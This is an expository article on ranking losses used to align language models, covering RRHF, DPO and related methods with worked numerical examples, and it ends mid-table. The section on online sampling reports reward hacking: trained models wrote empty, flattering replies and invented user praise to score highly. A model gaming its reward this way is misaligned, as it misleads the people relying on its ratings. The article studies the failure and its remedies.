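# Ranking losses for aligning language models: DPO, RRHF, PRO and the case for score constraints

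## How a ranking loss trains a language model

A ranking loss is a training objective that decreases as a language model scores better responses above worse ones. Developers use ranking losses late in training, when the model already writes fluent text but must learn which answers people prefer. Three of these losses date from 2023: RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO). All three train the model directly on ranked responses, without reinforcement learning. They widen the score gap between better and worse responses but set no limit on how low the scores can fall, and much of the later research concerns this missing limit.

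### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens before that position. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the three tokens of "It is Paris" have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.36.

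Over hundreds of tokens such products become awkwardly small, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write the log-probability of a response this way. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response y:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

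A log-probability never exceeds zero, but it has no lower limit. A probability of 0.1 has a logarithm of −2.3, a probability of 0.001 has a logarithm of −6.9, and the value goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one response raises the combined probability of the rest.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to change these probabilities. Developers collect prompts with good example responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more likely. The loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log P(y | x), which is zero when the example has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes SFT as reinforcing every token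 of every example with the same weight of 1. The loss has no term for responses that the model should avoid. Responses other than the examples lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to 1.

Preference data compare responses to the same prompt. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a judgment of which is better. The better one is called the preferred response and the other the dispreferred response. A ranked list orders several responses from best to worst. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. A list of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36.

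Such judgments are noisy. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The judgments are also purely relative, so a response labeled "chosen" was only judged better than the one it was paired with. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic rater to score dialogue pairs from the AI company Anthropic. The preferred responses averaged −1.24 and the dispreferred ones −1.48, while answers from Alpaca, a small open model that had not trained on these pairs, averaged −1.18. If the rater is right, the better response in a pair can be worse than what the model would already write.

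The established way to train on such judgments was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstrations. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a single number, higher for the responses that labelers preferred. Finally, the language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model rates them, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the language model towards higher ratings, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. Labelers preferred the output of InstructGPT, a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But PPO must hold four models in memory: the model in training, a frozen reference copy, the reward model and a value model that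 estimates how much reward to expect. It is also sensitive to its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose by hand. Both problems motivated RRHF, a simpler method whose loss needs only one or two models during training.

### Scores and response length

A ranking loss needs a numerical score for each response, which all three losses compute from the response's log-probability. RRHF and PRO divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. DPO keeps the sum over tokens and subtracts the log-probability of the same response under a reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually from before preference training. This difference can reverse the order of two responses, such as a short and a long answer to the same prompt.

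| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 5 | 20 |
| Probability of each token | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.031 | 0.0008 |
| Sum of the log-probabilities | −3.5 | −7.1 |
| Average per token | −0.69 | −0.36 |

The model assigns a higher probability to each token in the long response than to those in the short one, so the long response has the higher average log-probability. The short response has a much higher sum because it has fewer tokens, and each token adds a negative log-probability. If labelers preferred the long response, a loss that acts only on misordered pairs would do nothing when responses are scored by the average, because the order is already right. With the sum, the short response scores 3.7 higher, so the same loss would train the model to raise the long response's score relative to the short one's.

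Subtracting the reference model's value removes this disadvantage at the start of training, when the model and its frozen copy are identical and every score is zero. Length affects the scores again as soon as the model changes. If training raises the probability of every token in both responses by 5%, the short response's score rises by 0.24 and the long one's by 0.98, four times as much. Standard DPO does not correct for this.

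Gorbatovski and colleagues note that averaging a response's log-probability over its tokens gives a quantity that is no longer a strict probability measure. Converted back from logarithms, the two averages in the table are 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1. A limit on the average therefore only loosely limits what the model will write. When the average falls by 0.1, a 5-token response becomes 1.6 times less likely, and a 20-token response becomes 7.4 times less likely.

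### From scores to preferences

Scores turn into a training objective through a model of how people choose. For pairs, the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality r and that the chance of a labeler preferring y⁺ to y⁻ depends on the two qualities as follows:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻)) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses of equal quality each win half the time. A score lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The reward model in RLHF learns by minimizing −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), the negative log-likelihood of the labelers' choices. Replacing r with the language model's own score turns this expression into a ranking loss that needs no separate reward model.

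For longer lists, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeler picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses in the order y₁, y₂, y₃:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)) × exp(r₂) / (exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

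With qualities of 2, 1 and 0, the two factors are 0.67 and 0.73, so this order has a probability of 0.49, compared with one in six if labelers ranked at random. Ranking K responses takes K − 1 choices, because only one response is left for last place. With two responses, there is one choice and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Plackett–Luce treats the whole ranking as one event, whereas Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs. For nine responses, their method gives 36 comparisons, while Plackett–Luce has eight choices.

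Both formulas depend only on differences between the scores r. Adding 10 to every r multiplies each numerator and denominator by the same factor, so no probability changes. This is harmless in a reward model, which can be shifted by a constant after training. The InstructGPT team did this so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. A language model can't be corrected this way, because its scores come from the probabilities with which it generates text. Subtracting 10 from the log-probability of each of two responses doesn't change how they compare, but it makes each about 22,000 times less likely to be generated.

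### The common form of the losses

The margin m = s⁺ − s⁻ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the dispreferred one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that several well-known losses for pairs have the form f(m), where f is convex (its slope never decreases as m increases) and slopes downward at m = 0. So when the two scores are equal, a small increase in the margin lowers the loss. They measure scores relative to a reference model, but the algebra is the same for other scores.

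A training step moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, the negative gradient. By the chain rule, that direction splits into two parts:

−∇L = w⁺ ∇s⁺ − w⁻ ∇s⁻

The gradient ∇s⁺ is the direction of parameter change that raises the preferred score most steeply, and ∇s⁻ is the same for the dispreferred score. The step moves along ∇s⁺ and against ∇s⁻. The gradient weights w⁺ and w⁻ set how hard the step pushes each score. When the loss depends on the margin alone, both weights equal −f′(m), the steepness of the loss at the current margin. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives such a split for any loss built from the two log-probabilities, including losses that are not functions of the margin. The model and the data determine the directions, so the design of the loss affects the step only through the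 two weights.

The weights can differ between responses. RRHF adds an SFT term that gives the best response an extra push upward. Averaging over tokens also changes the weights if we measure the push on the whole log-probability, as Chen and colleagues do. Each weight is then divided by the response's length, so a 20-token response gets a quarter of the push that a 5-token response gets.

The shape of f determines how the weight changes as the margin grows. DPO uses a logistic function. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge, which falls in a straight line and then stays flat, and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a square. With all scaling factors set to 1, the weights are as follows.

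| Loss | f(m) | Weight at m = 0 | at m = 0.5 | at m = 2 | at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 2 | 1 | −2 | −6 |

The hinge loss has a constant gradient until the margin reaches 1 and zero gradient after that. The squared loss is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises again beyond it, so training reduces margins above 1, as the negative weights in the table show. The logistic loss's gradient shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Tang and colleagues point out that if the model can completely separate preferred from dispreferred responses, this loss keeps driving the margin towards infinity.

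Disagreement among labelers would in principle limit the margin. If many people judged the same pair and 73% of them chose the same response, the logistic loss would settle at a margin of about 1, where σ(m) equals 0.73. With only one judgment per pair, the data don't determine that stopping point.

Ranking losses can differ in how they score a response, what sets their gradient weights, and when they stop pushing scores up or down. RRHF, DPO and PRO differ in all three. These properties describe only how hard the loss pushes, and a response's score can fall even when the loss pushes it up. All scores depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers the score of a dispreferred response can also lower the score of a similar preferred one.

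### A wider margin and a less likely response

A small example shows what a loss on the margin does not determine. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares several losses for a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred response 0.1. All other responses to the prompt share the remaining 0.5. Suppose training ends with the values in the second row below.

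| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All others | Ratio of preferred to dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| After training | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 20 |
| Another model with the same ratio | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 20 |

The ratio has risen from 4 to 20. The log margin has grown from 1.39 to 3.00, a gain of 1.61 over the reference model, and the logistic loss on that gain has fallen from 0.69 to 0.18. Measured by this loss, the training went well, but the preferred response is half as likely as before, and 79% of the probability lies on responses that nobody ranked.

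The model in the last row has doubled the probability of the preferred response, which most people would call the better outcome. Its loss is also 0.18 because its ratio is the same. Any loss that depends only on the margin is equal for these two models.

The two responses also differ in how much they can raise the ratio. Going from 4 to 20 takes a factor of 5. The preferred response can contribute at most a factor of 2.5, since its probability cannot rise above 1. The dispreferred response could contribute the whole factor if its probability fell from 0.1 to 0.02. Because log-probability has no lower bound, that probability could keep falling and raise the ratio by any factor.

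Chen and colleagues list three ways for a margin to grow. Both log-probabilities can rise, the preferred one faster; both can fall, the preferred one more slowly; or the preferred one can hold or rise while the dispreferred one falls. The example follows the second pattern, which also occurs in real training runs. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked both log-probabilities while training models to summarize Reddit posts. The margin grew in the two cases they plot, but both log-probabilities drifted upward in one and fell in the other. A fall in the probability of preferred responses while the preference loss improves is called likelihood displacement.

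The example makes the extent of this harm look clearer than it is. Real responses are many tokens long, so each has a tiny probability, like the 0.0008 of the 20-token answer above. Unranked responses therefore hold nearly all the probability both before and after training. The harm depends on which of them gain probability. Those responses may be paraphrases of the preferred response or worse than anything in the dataset, and the margin gives no information about them.

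How the probability of the preferred responses should change also depends on where they came from. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues argue that it should rise, or at least not fall, when the responses are close to ideal, for instance when a stronger model wrote them or when they are human demonstrations of how to solve a mathematics problem. They acknowledge that the right change is unclear when both responses in a pair come from a model still in training, as in early RLHF work. The Alpaca figures are consistent with this, since a model that already writes better answers than the preferred ones in its data may lose little by making those less likely.

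## RRHF: a loss that stops once the order is right

A team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy introduced RRHF in April 2023. Its ranking loss is zero when the model already scores the better of two responses higher. Otherwise, the loss pushes the better response's score up and the worse one's down with constant force until the order is right.

### From ranked responses to a loss

Training starts with several responses to each prompt, which can come from any source, including the model itself, other language models and people. In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues used six responses per prompt, four generated by the model before training and the two from the dataset. A reward model or human labelers then rate the responses. Because the responses are collected and rated in advance, the training run needs only one model in memory.

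Each response gets a score s, its log-probability divided by its number of tokens. For each pair in which the lower-rated response has the higher score, the ranking term adds the difference between the two scores. A second term is ordinary SFT on the highest-rated response.

L_rank = sum over all pairs of max(0, s_worse − s_better)

L = L_rank − log P(y_best | x)

For a single pair with margin m, the ranking term is max(0, −m). This is a hinge with its corner at a margin of 0, where the SLiC example in the previous section had it at 1. The slope is −1 while m is negative and 0 once m is positive, which gives the gradient weights:

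w⁺ = w⁻ = 1 if s⁺ < s⁻

w⁺ = w⁻ = 0 if s⁺ > s⁻

A pair out of order by 0.01 therefore gets the same push as a pair out of order by 3. In a longer list, the pushes from different pairs add up. Suppose a model scores four responses as follows.

| Response | Score | Misordered with | Net push from the ranking term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | −0.9 | B, D | 2 up |
| B | −0.6 | A | 1 down |
| C | −1.2 | D | 1 up |
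| D (worst) | −0.8 | A, C | 2 down |

Three of the six pairs are in the wrong order, so the ranking term is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. That term pushes B down because B scores above A, even though B is the second-best response. The SFT term pushes A up further.

In the earlier example, the preferred response has a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1. If both responses have five tokens, their scores are −0.18 and −0.46, so the order is right and the ranking term is zero. Only the SFT term remains, and it raises the preferred response's probability. RRHF's total loss also distinguishes between the two trained models that had the same ratio of 20 and the same logistic loss on the margin. It is 1.61 for the model that halved the preferred response's probability to 0.2 and 0.22 for the model that doubled it to 0.8.

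Now suppose labelers had preferred the other response, the one with probability 0.1. The ranking term would push until the two scores were equal. It is zero whether both probabilities are 0.2 or both are 0.001, so only the SFT term determines the probabilities at which they tie.

The SFT term in RRHF is a sum over tokens, while the scores in the ranking term are averages. For a 100-token response, the gradient of one misordered pair with respect to the response's total log-probability is therefore 100 times smaller than that of the SFT term. Training code that also averages the SFT loss would put the two terms on the same scale.

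### The margins that RRHF dropped

The hinge comes from *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method for training models to summarize news articles. *BRIO* generated several summaries of each article with BART, a standard summarization model, and ranked them by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. BART gave the best candidate a higher probability than the worst only 54.8% of the time. After training with a hinge loss on the ranked candidates and SFT on the human summary, it did so 79.6% of the time. The model's own summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles also improved, from 44.29 to 47.78 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words.

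BRIO's hinge requires a lead that grows with the distance in rank. With i and j for the positions of the better and the worse candidate and λ for a constant, each pair adds

max(0, s_j − s_i + (j − i)λ)

If λ were 0.1, the best candidate would have to score 0.1 above the second and 0.3 above the fourth before the loss for those pairs reached zero. Yuan and colleagues left these margins out because they got good results without them and tuning λ takes time, but they give no figures for the comparison.

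Later evidence suggests that a margin can help. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a hinge to the same per-token averages but keeps training on a pair until the preferred response leads by a target margin γ. The loss has no SFT term, and at γ = 0 it is RRHF's ranking term for a single pair. Wu, Huang and colleagues trained 8- and 9-billion-parameter models with six values of γ between 0 and 1 and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by another language model. As γ increased, the win rate rose at first and then fell, although the average margin on the training data kept growing. With γ at 0.4, 48% of the pairs had passed the target margin after 200 training steps and 58% after 400, so those pairs no longer directly affected training.

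SimPO is the most useful comparison for judging the hinge itself, because it puts the same per-token averages into a logistic loss. On the Llama-3 model, Wu and colleagues report length-corrected win rates of 57.7% for RePO and 55.6% for SimPO. DPO, which differs from RePO in how it scores responses as well as in its loss, reached 48.2%. A loss that stops completely therefore did at least as well here as one that fades out, though the lead over SimPO is small and was reported by RePO's developers.

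### The 2023 results on dialogue data

Yuan and colleagues ran their main experiments on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, mostly with the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. A reward model ranked the training responses and graded the finished models. The table gives the average reward for each version of Alpaca, where higher is better, and the perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2, an older language model. A sharp rise in perplexity usually means that the text has become strange.

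| Training of Alpaca-7B | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| PPO | −1.03 | 13.84 |
| RRHF, diverse beam search | −1.03 | 14.75 |
| RRHF, top-p sampling | −0.96 | 14.41 |
| RRHF, plain beam search | −1.03 | 14.37 |
| The same without the ranking term | −1.14 | 14.74 |
| RRHF, online sampling | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| RRHF, online sampling with a KL penalty | −0.86 | 19.76 |

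The first three RRHF rows differ in how Alpaca generated its four training responses. Beam search looks for the most probable responses, diverse beam search makes them differ from one another, and top-p sampling draws tokens at random. PPO also used top-p sampling, so the closest comparison between the methods is RRHF's −0.96 against PPO's −1.03. That gap is larger than the spread of three repeated RRHF runs with diverse beam search, which scored between −1.01 and −1.05. RRHF worked with the ordinary SFT settings, but the PPO settings came from a software library's configuration for a different model, and tuning them for Alpaca might have improved PPO's score.

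Human judges saw no real difference between RRHF and PPO. In 100 comparisons, RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. That margin of two is too small to support Yuan and colleagues' reading of the result as a win for RRHF, especially since pairs of annotators agreed only 57.7% of the time. RRHF did clearly better against the preferred responses in the dataset, with 59 wins, 30 ties and 11 losses.

RRHF training also made the model's scores a better measure of quality. Before training, Alpaca gave the preferred response the higher score in 45% of test pairs, which is worse than guessing. RRHF raised this to 62%, while PPO raised it only to 46%. The reward model that supplied the rankings reached 68%.

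The quality of the training responses largely determined how good the model became. In the run with diverse beam search, the best of the six responses to each prompt had an average reward of −0.95, and the trained model came close to that. When Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca only on the dataset's two responses to each prompt, the better of which averaged −1.28, its average reward fell from −1.18 to −1.31.

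### What the two terms contribute

The trained model ends up close to the best response in its list, but SFT on that response explained only part of the gain in the 2023 experiment. The reward rose from −1.18 to −1.03 with the ranking term, but only to −1.14 without it. Yuan and colleagues also tried multiplying the ranking term by 10 and by 100. They report worse results, without giving numbers, although BRIO had worked best with a weight of 100.

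In a more recent experiment, most of the improvement came from SFT. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on long sums with several additions and subtractions. Their variant of RRHF gives more weight to pairs of answers with a larger difference in quality, and the model ranked its own answers. They then removed parts of the loss one at a time and measured how often a single answer was correct.

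| Version of the loss | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 10.6% |
| Full loss | 39.8% |
| Without the quality weights | 39.6% |
| Without the hinge | 36.6% |
| Without the SFT term | 6.7% |

Without the hinge, the loss keeps widening the gap in pairs that are already in the right order. Removing the hinge lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on a test of 200 questions, which is modest support for stopping. Removing the SFT term was far worse and left the model less accurate than before training. In a separate test, Hiss and colleagues varied the weight of the ranking term. The best setting was only 1.1 points better than SFT alone, and weights of 0.5 or more did harm. They caution that the model ranked its own answers poorly, so the ranking term might have been more useful with a better ranking.

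BRIO had shown the same dependence on SFT. A model trained with the ranking loss alone could still choose between finished summaries but could no longer write them. The hinge only compares whole responses and does not keep the individual tokens probable. RePO shows that a hinge can work without SFT, at least when training starts from an instruction-following model and lasts fewer than 500 steps. Some later variants of DPO add an SFT term as a safeguard.

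On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Hiss and colleagues found RRHF weaker than DPO. They trained only on problems that the model already solved every time, so the rankings compared correct solutions by quality. The untrained model scored 67.8% on the test problems. When a larger model ranked the solutions, RRHF reached 70.3% and DPO 75.5%. When the model ranked its own solutions, DPO reached 69.3%, but RRHF fell to 55.4%. The model's own rankings tended to conflict with the larger model's, and RRHF learns from all eight solutions to a problem, whereas DPO uses only the top and bottom ones. Hiss and colleagues also suggest that DPO's reference model limits how far training can move the model, while RRHF has only its SFT term to do this.

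### Online sampling and reward hacking

The experiments described so far used responses fixed before training. Yuan and colleagues also tried online sampling, in which the model writes new responses during training and the reward model rates them. Every 32 steps, they refreshed the model that wrote the responses. The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, far above any other run, while perplexity climbed to 63.78. The replies had become friendly but empty, consisting only of thanks, statements that the model was glad to help, and offers of more help.

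This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high ratings without doing what the ratings are meant to measure. It grows through a feedback loop. When the model happens to write a reply that the reward model overrates, that reply goes to the top of the list, and both terms of the loss make it more likely. The next batch then contains more such replies. The loop can't start with fixed responses, because the model's new replies never enter the training data.

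The remedy was a KL penalty, which lowers a response's rating when the model has become much more likely to write it than it was before training:

adjusted rating = rating − 0.01 × log(P_now(y | x) / P_start(y | x))

If each token of a 50-token reply has become 7.4 times as likely, the logarithm is 100 and the reply loses 1 point. That is large compared with the total rise in reward of 1.52 points, from −1.18 to 0.34. With the penalty, the reward settled at −0.86 and perplexity at 19.76. The reward was still higher than PPO's, but the method now needed a reference model and another setting to tune, as PPO does.

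The ranking loss left perplexity almost unchanged when the responses were fixed, and the remedy for the online failure changed the ratings rather than the loss, so the failure doesn't reveal a fault in the loss. Yuan and colleagues note that PPO can have the same problem, and so can a method that samples several answers and keeps the highest rated. They removed the ranking term only in tests with fixed responses, so their results can't separate its contribution to the online failure from the SFT term's.

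Milder forms of the problem appeared when the researchers trained in rounds, sampling new responses from the latest model at the start of each round. The average reward improved from −1.02 to −0.96 and then −0.94, but the models also learned to add an invented exchange in which the user praised the answer. The researchers had to cut this text off before grading.

Perplexity isn't a reliable warning sign either. In a second online experiment, the smaller GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations. Without a KL penalty, the reward reached 0.99 out of 1 and perplexity stayed at 32.1, the same as with fixed responses. Yet the model learned to end very different reviews with the sentence "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone."

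### RRHF in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use RRHF mainly as a point of comparison. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as a way to learn from a whole ranking and gives the SFT term an adjustable weight that the original did not have. *ConfPO* (2025) includes it among the baselines on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another automatically judged benchmark.

RRHF usually trails newer losses. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) lists length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 37.9% for RRHF and 48.2% for DPO, both with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. These figures are taken from the 2024 SimPO paper, not from a new test. SimPO reached 51.9% when the 2026 team trained it and 55.6% in RePO's comparison, so small gaps in these tables are hard to interpret, but RRHF's ten-point deficit to DPO is much larger than that difference between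 runs.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) cites RRHF for directly penalizing disagreement between a ranking and the model's likelihoods, but uses a Plackett–Luce version of DPO and a newer ranking method as its baselines. BRIO's original hinge loss, with its margins, is still used for summarization. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps that loss but ranks candidate summaries by their similarity to one another, to reduce invented content.

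## DPO: a loss measured against a reference model

DPO is derived from an objective that already includes a KL penalty, whereas Yuan and colleagues added one to RRHF only after online sampling had gone wrong. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from this objective, which RLHF optimizes with reinforcement learning, and turns it into a loss on preference pairs. The loss needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Unlike RRHF's ranking term, it keeps pushing the scores of the two responses apart however wide the margin becomes.

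### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The last stage of RLHF looks for a model that earns high rewards without moving far from the reference model. With P for the model in training, P_ref for the reference model and r(x, y) for the reward, the goal is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β KL(P ‖ P_ref)

KL(P ‖ P_ref) = average of log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x))

Both averages are over responses generated by P. The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows when P often generates responses that P_ref would rarely generate. Developers choose the positive constant β, which sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

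For a given reward, this problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, the average of log(P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now take the reference probabilities, multiply each by exp(r/β) and rescale them so that they add up to 1:

P\*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of P_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

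In terms of P\*, the quantity to minimize is KL(P ‖ P\*) − log Z(x). Only the KL divergence depends on P, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is P\*.

In the running example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4, the dispreferred one 0.1 and all others combined 0.5. Suppose their rewards are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.

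| | Preferred | Dispreferred | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

A smaller β makes movement cheaper, so the same rewards change the model more.

Nobody can compute P\* this way for real text, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

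r(x, y) = β log(P\*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

For the preferred response with β = 0.1, the two terms are 0.052 and 0.048, which add up to the assumed reward of 0.1. The second term is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels, along with the sum in it that nobody can compute.

What remains expresses the labelers' choices through the optimal language model alone. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training in its place and fit it to the choices by maximum likelihood. With s = log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x) as the score and m = s⁺ − s⁻ as the margin, the loss for a pair is

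L_DPO = −log σ(βm) = log(1 + exp(−βm))

This is the logistic loss with s multiplied by β. The product βs acts as a reward that the language model defines implicitly, hence the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

The reference model is normally the SFT model that generated the responses in the dataset. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune another model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

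They also prove that the rewriting loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model. Each family of such functions contains one member of the form βs, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The proof assumes that the language model can produce any probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that a real network, with its fixed set of parameters, can express only some of the possible reward functions. Exact equivalence with RLHF therefore holds for an idealized model.

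### The version for ranked lists

The same substitution works in the Plackett–Luce model. Each choice in a ranking is between responses to one prompt, so Z(x) cancels at every stage, as Wu and colleagues show in their 2026 work on listwise preferences. With g_k = βs_k for the response in place k, the loss for K responses is

L = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of −log( exp(g_k) / (exp(g_k) + exp(g_k₊₁) + … + exp(g_K)) )

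For K = 2 this is the pairwise loss. Before training every g is zero, so each of the six possible orders of three responses has a probability of one in six and the loss is 1.79. The loss falls to 0.72 when the values of g, from the best response to the worst, are 2, 1 and 0. With β = 0.1, reaching those values requires the log-probability of the best response minus that of the worst to rise by 20 from its value before training.

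Rafailov and colleagues derived this version in an appendix, but their experiments used only pairs. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, applied it to models that describe videos. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a detailed caption and then add errors one at a time, so that each caption had one more than the last. The order of the captions is therefore certain, which is rarely true of human rankings.

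The table shows relevance scores on a ten-point scale for the one-billion-parameter PerceptionLM on one of the two test sets. MPO is a variant of DPO that uses every caption in the chain but ignores the order of the captions below the top one.

| Training | Captions used | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The best | 6.35 |
| Pairwise DPO | The best two | 7.57 |
| MPO | All, without the order below the top | 7.57 |
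| Listwise DPO | All, in order | 7.67 |

MPO used the same captions and scored no higher than pairwise DPO, so the order itself seems to account for the last gain. But that gain, a tenth of a point, is small next to pairwise DPO's improvement over SFT, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both supplied the captions and served as the judge.

### The gradient and the role of β

The slope of log(1 + exp(−βm)) with respect to m is −β exp(−βm) / (1 + exp(−βm)), which simplifies to −βσ(−βm). Both gradient weights are the negative of this slope:

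w⁺ = w⁻ = β σ(−βm)

The factor σ(−βm) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that a labeler would choose the dispreferred response. The push is therefore strongest when the implicit reward has the pair in the wrong order. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the formula with the two responses swapped inside the sigmoid, which would make the push grow with the margin. The main text has it right.)

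The frozen reference model contributes no gradient and affects training only through the margin. It makes every margin zero at the start of training, so all pairs initially get the same weight, β/2, including pairs that the model already orders correctly. RRHF's ranking term has no effect on the pair with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, whereas DPO initially gives it the same weight as any other pair.

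Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default. In the running example, the weight starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.050. Once the ratio of the two probabilities has risen from 4 to 20, the margin is 1.61 and the weight has fallen only to 0.046. In general, if the ratio has grown by a factor F, the weight is β / (1 + F^β).

| Growth of the ratio | Margin | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
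| None | 0 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 5 times | 1.6 | 0.046 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| 1 million times | 13.8 | 0.020 | 0.000001 |

The weight drops to half its starting value when F^β reaches 3. For this to happen, the ratio must triple if β = 1, but must grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, if β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, if the preferred response's probability stayed at 0.4, the dispreferred response's probability would have to fall from 0.1 to less than two in a million.

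So β multiplies the push and sets how wide the margin must be before the push fades. A small β makes the push weaker at first but longer lasting. The multiplication matters less than it appears to in the table, because Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor like β.

The second effect matches the role of β in the RLHF objective, where it converts changes in log-probability into reward. If 73% of a large group of labelers prefer the same response in a pair, the loss is lowest when βm is about 1. With β = 1, the ratio has then grown by a factor of about 2.7, and with β = 0.1, by a factor of about 22,000. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from the reference for the same strength of preference.

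These factors look extreme because the example treats whole responses as having ordinary probabilities. DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so long responses reach wide margins quickly. If the preferred response doesn't change, a dispreferred response of 100 tokens reaches a margin of 11 when each token becomes only about 10% less likely. At that margin, the weight with β = 0.1 has halved. In real training, the sigmoid can weaken the push after a modest change in token probabilities, though the push never stops entirely.

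### Why the loss has no finite minimum

The loss is positive for any finite margin, because exp(−βm) is greater than zero, and it approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. The margin grows without limit as the dispreferred response's probability shrinks towards zero, even if the preferred response's probability stays fixed at any value above zero.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | All others | Loss with β = 0.1 |
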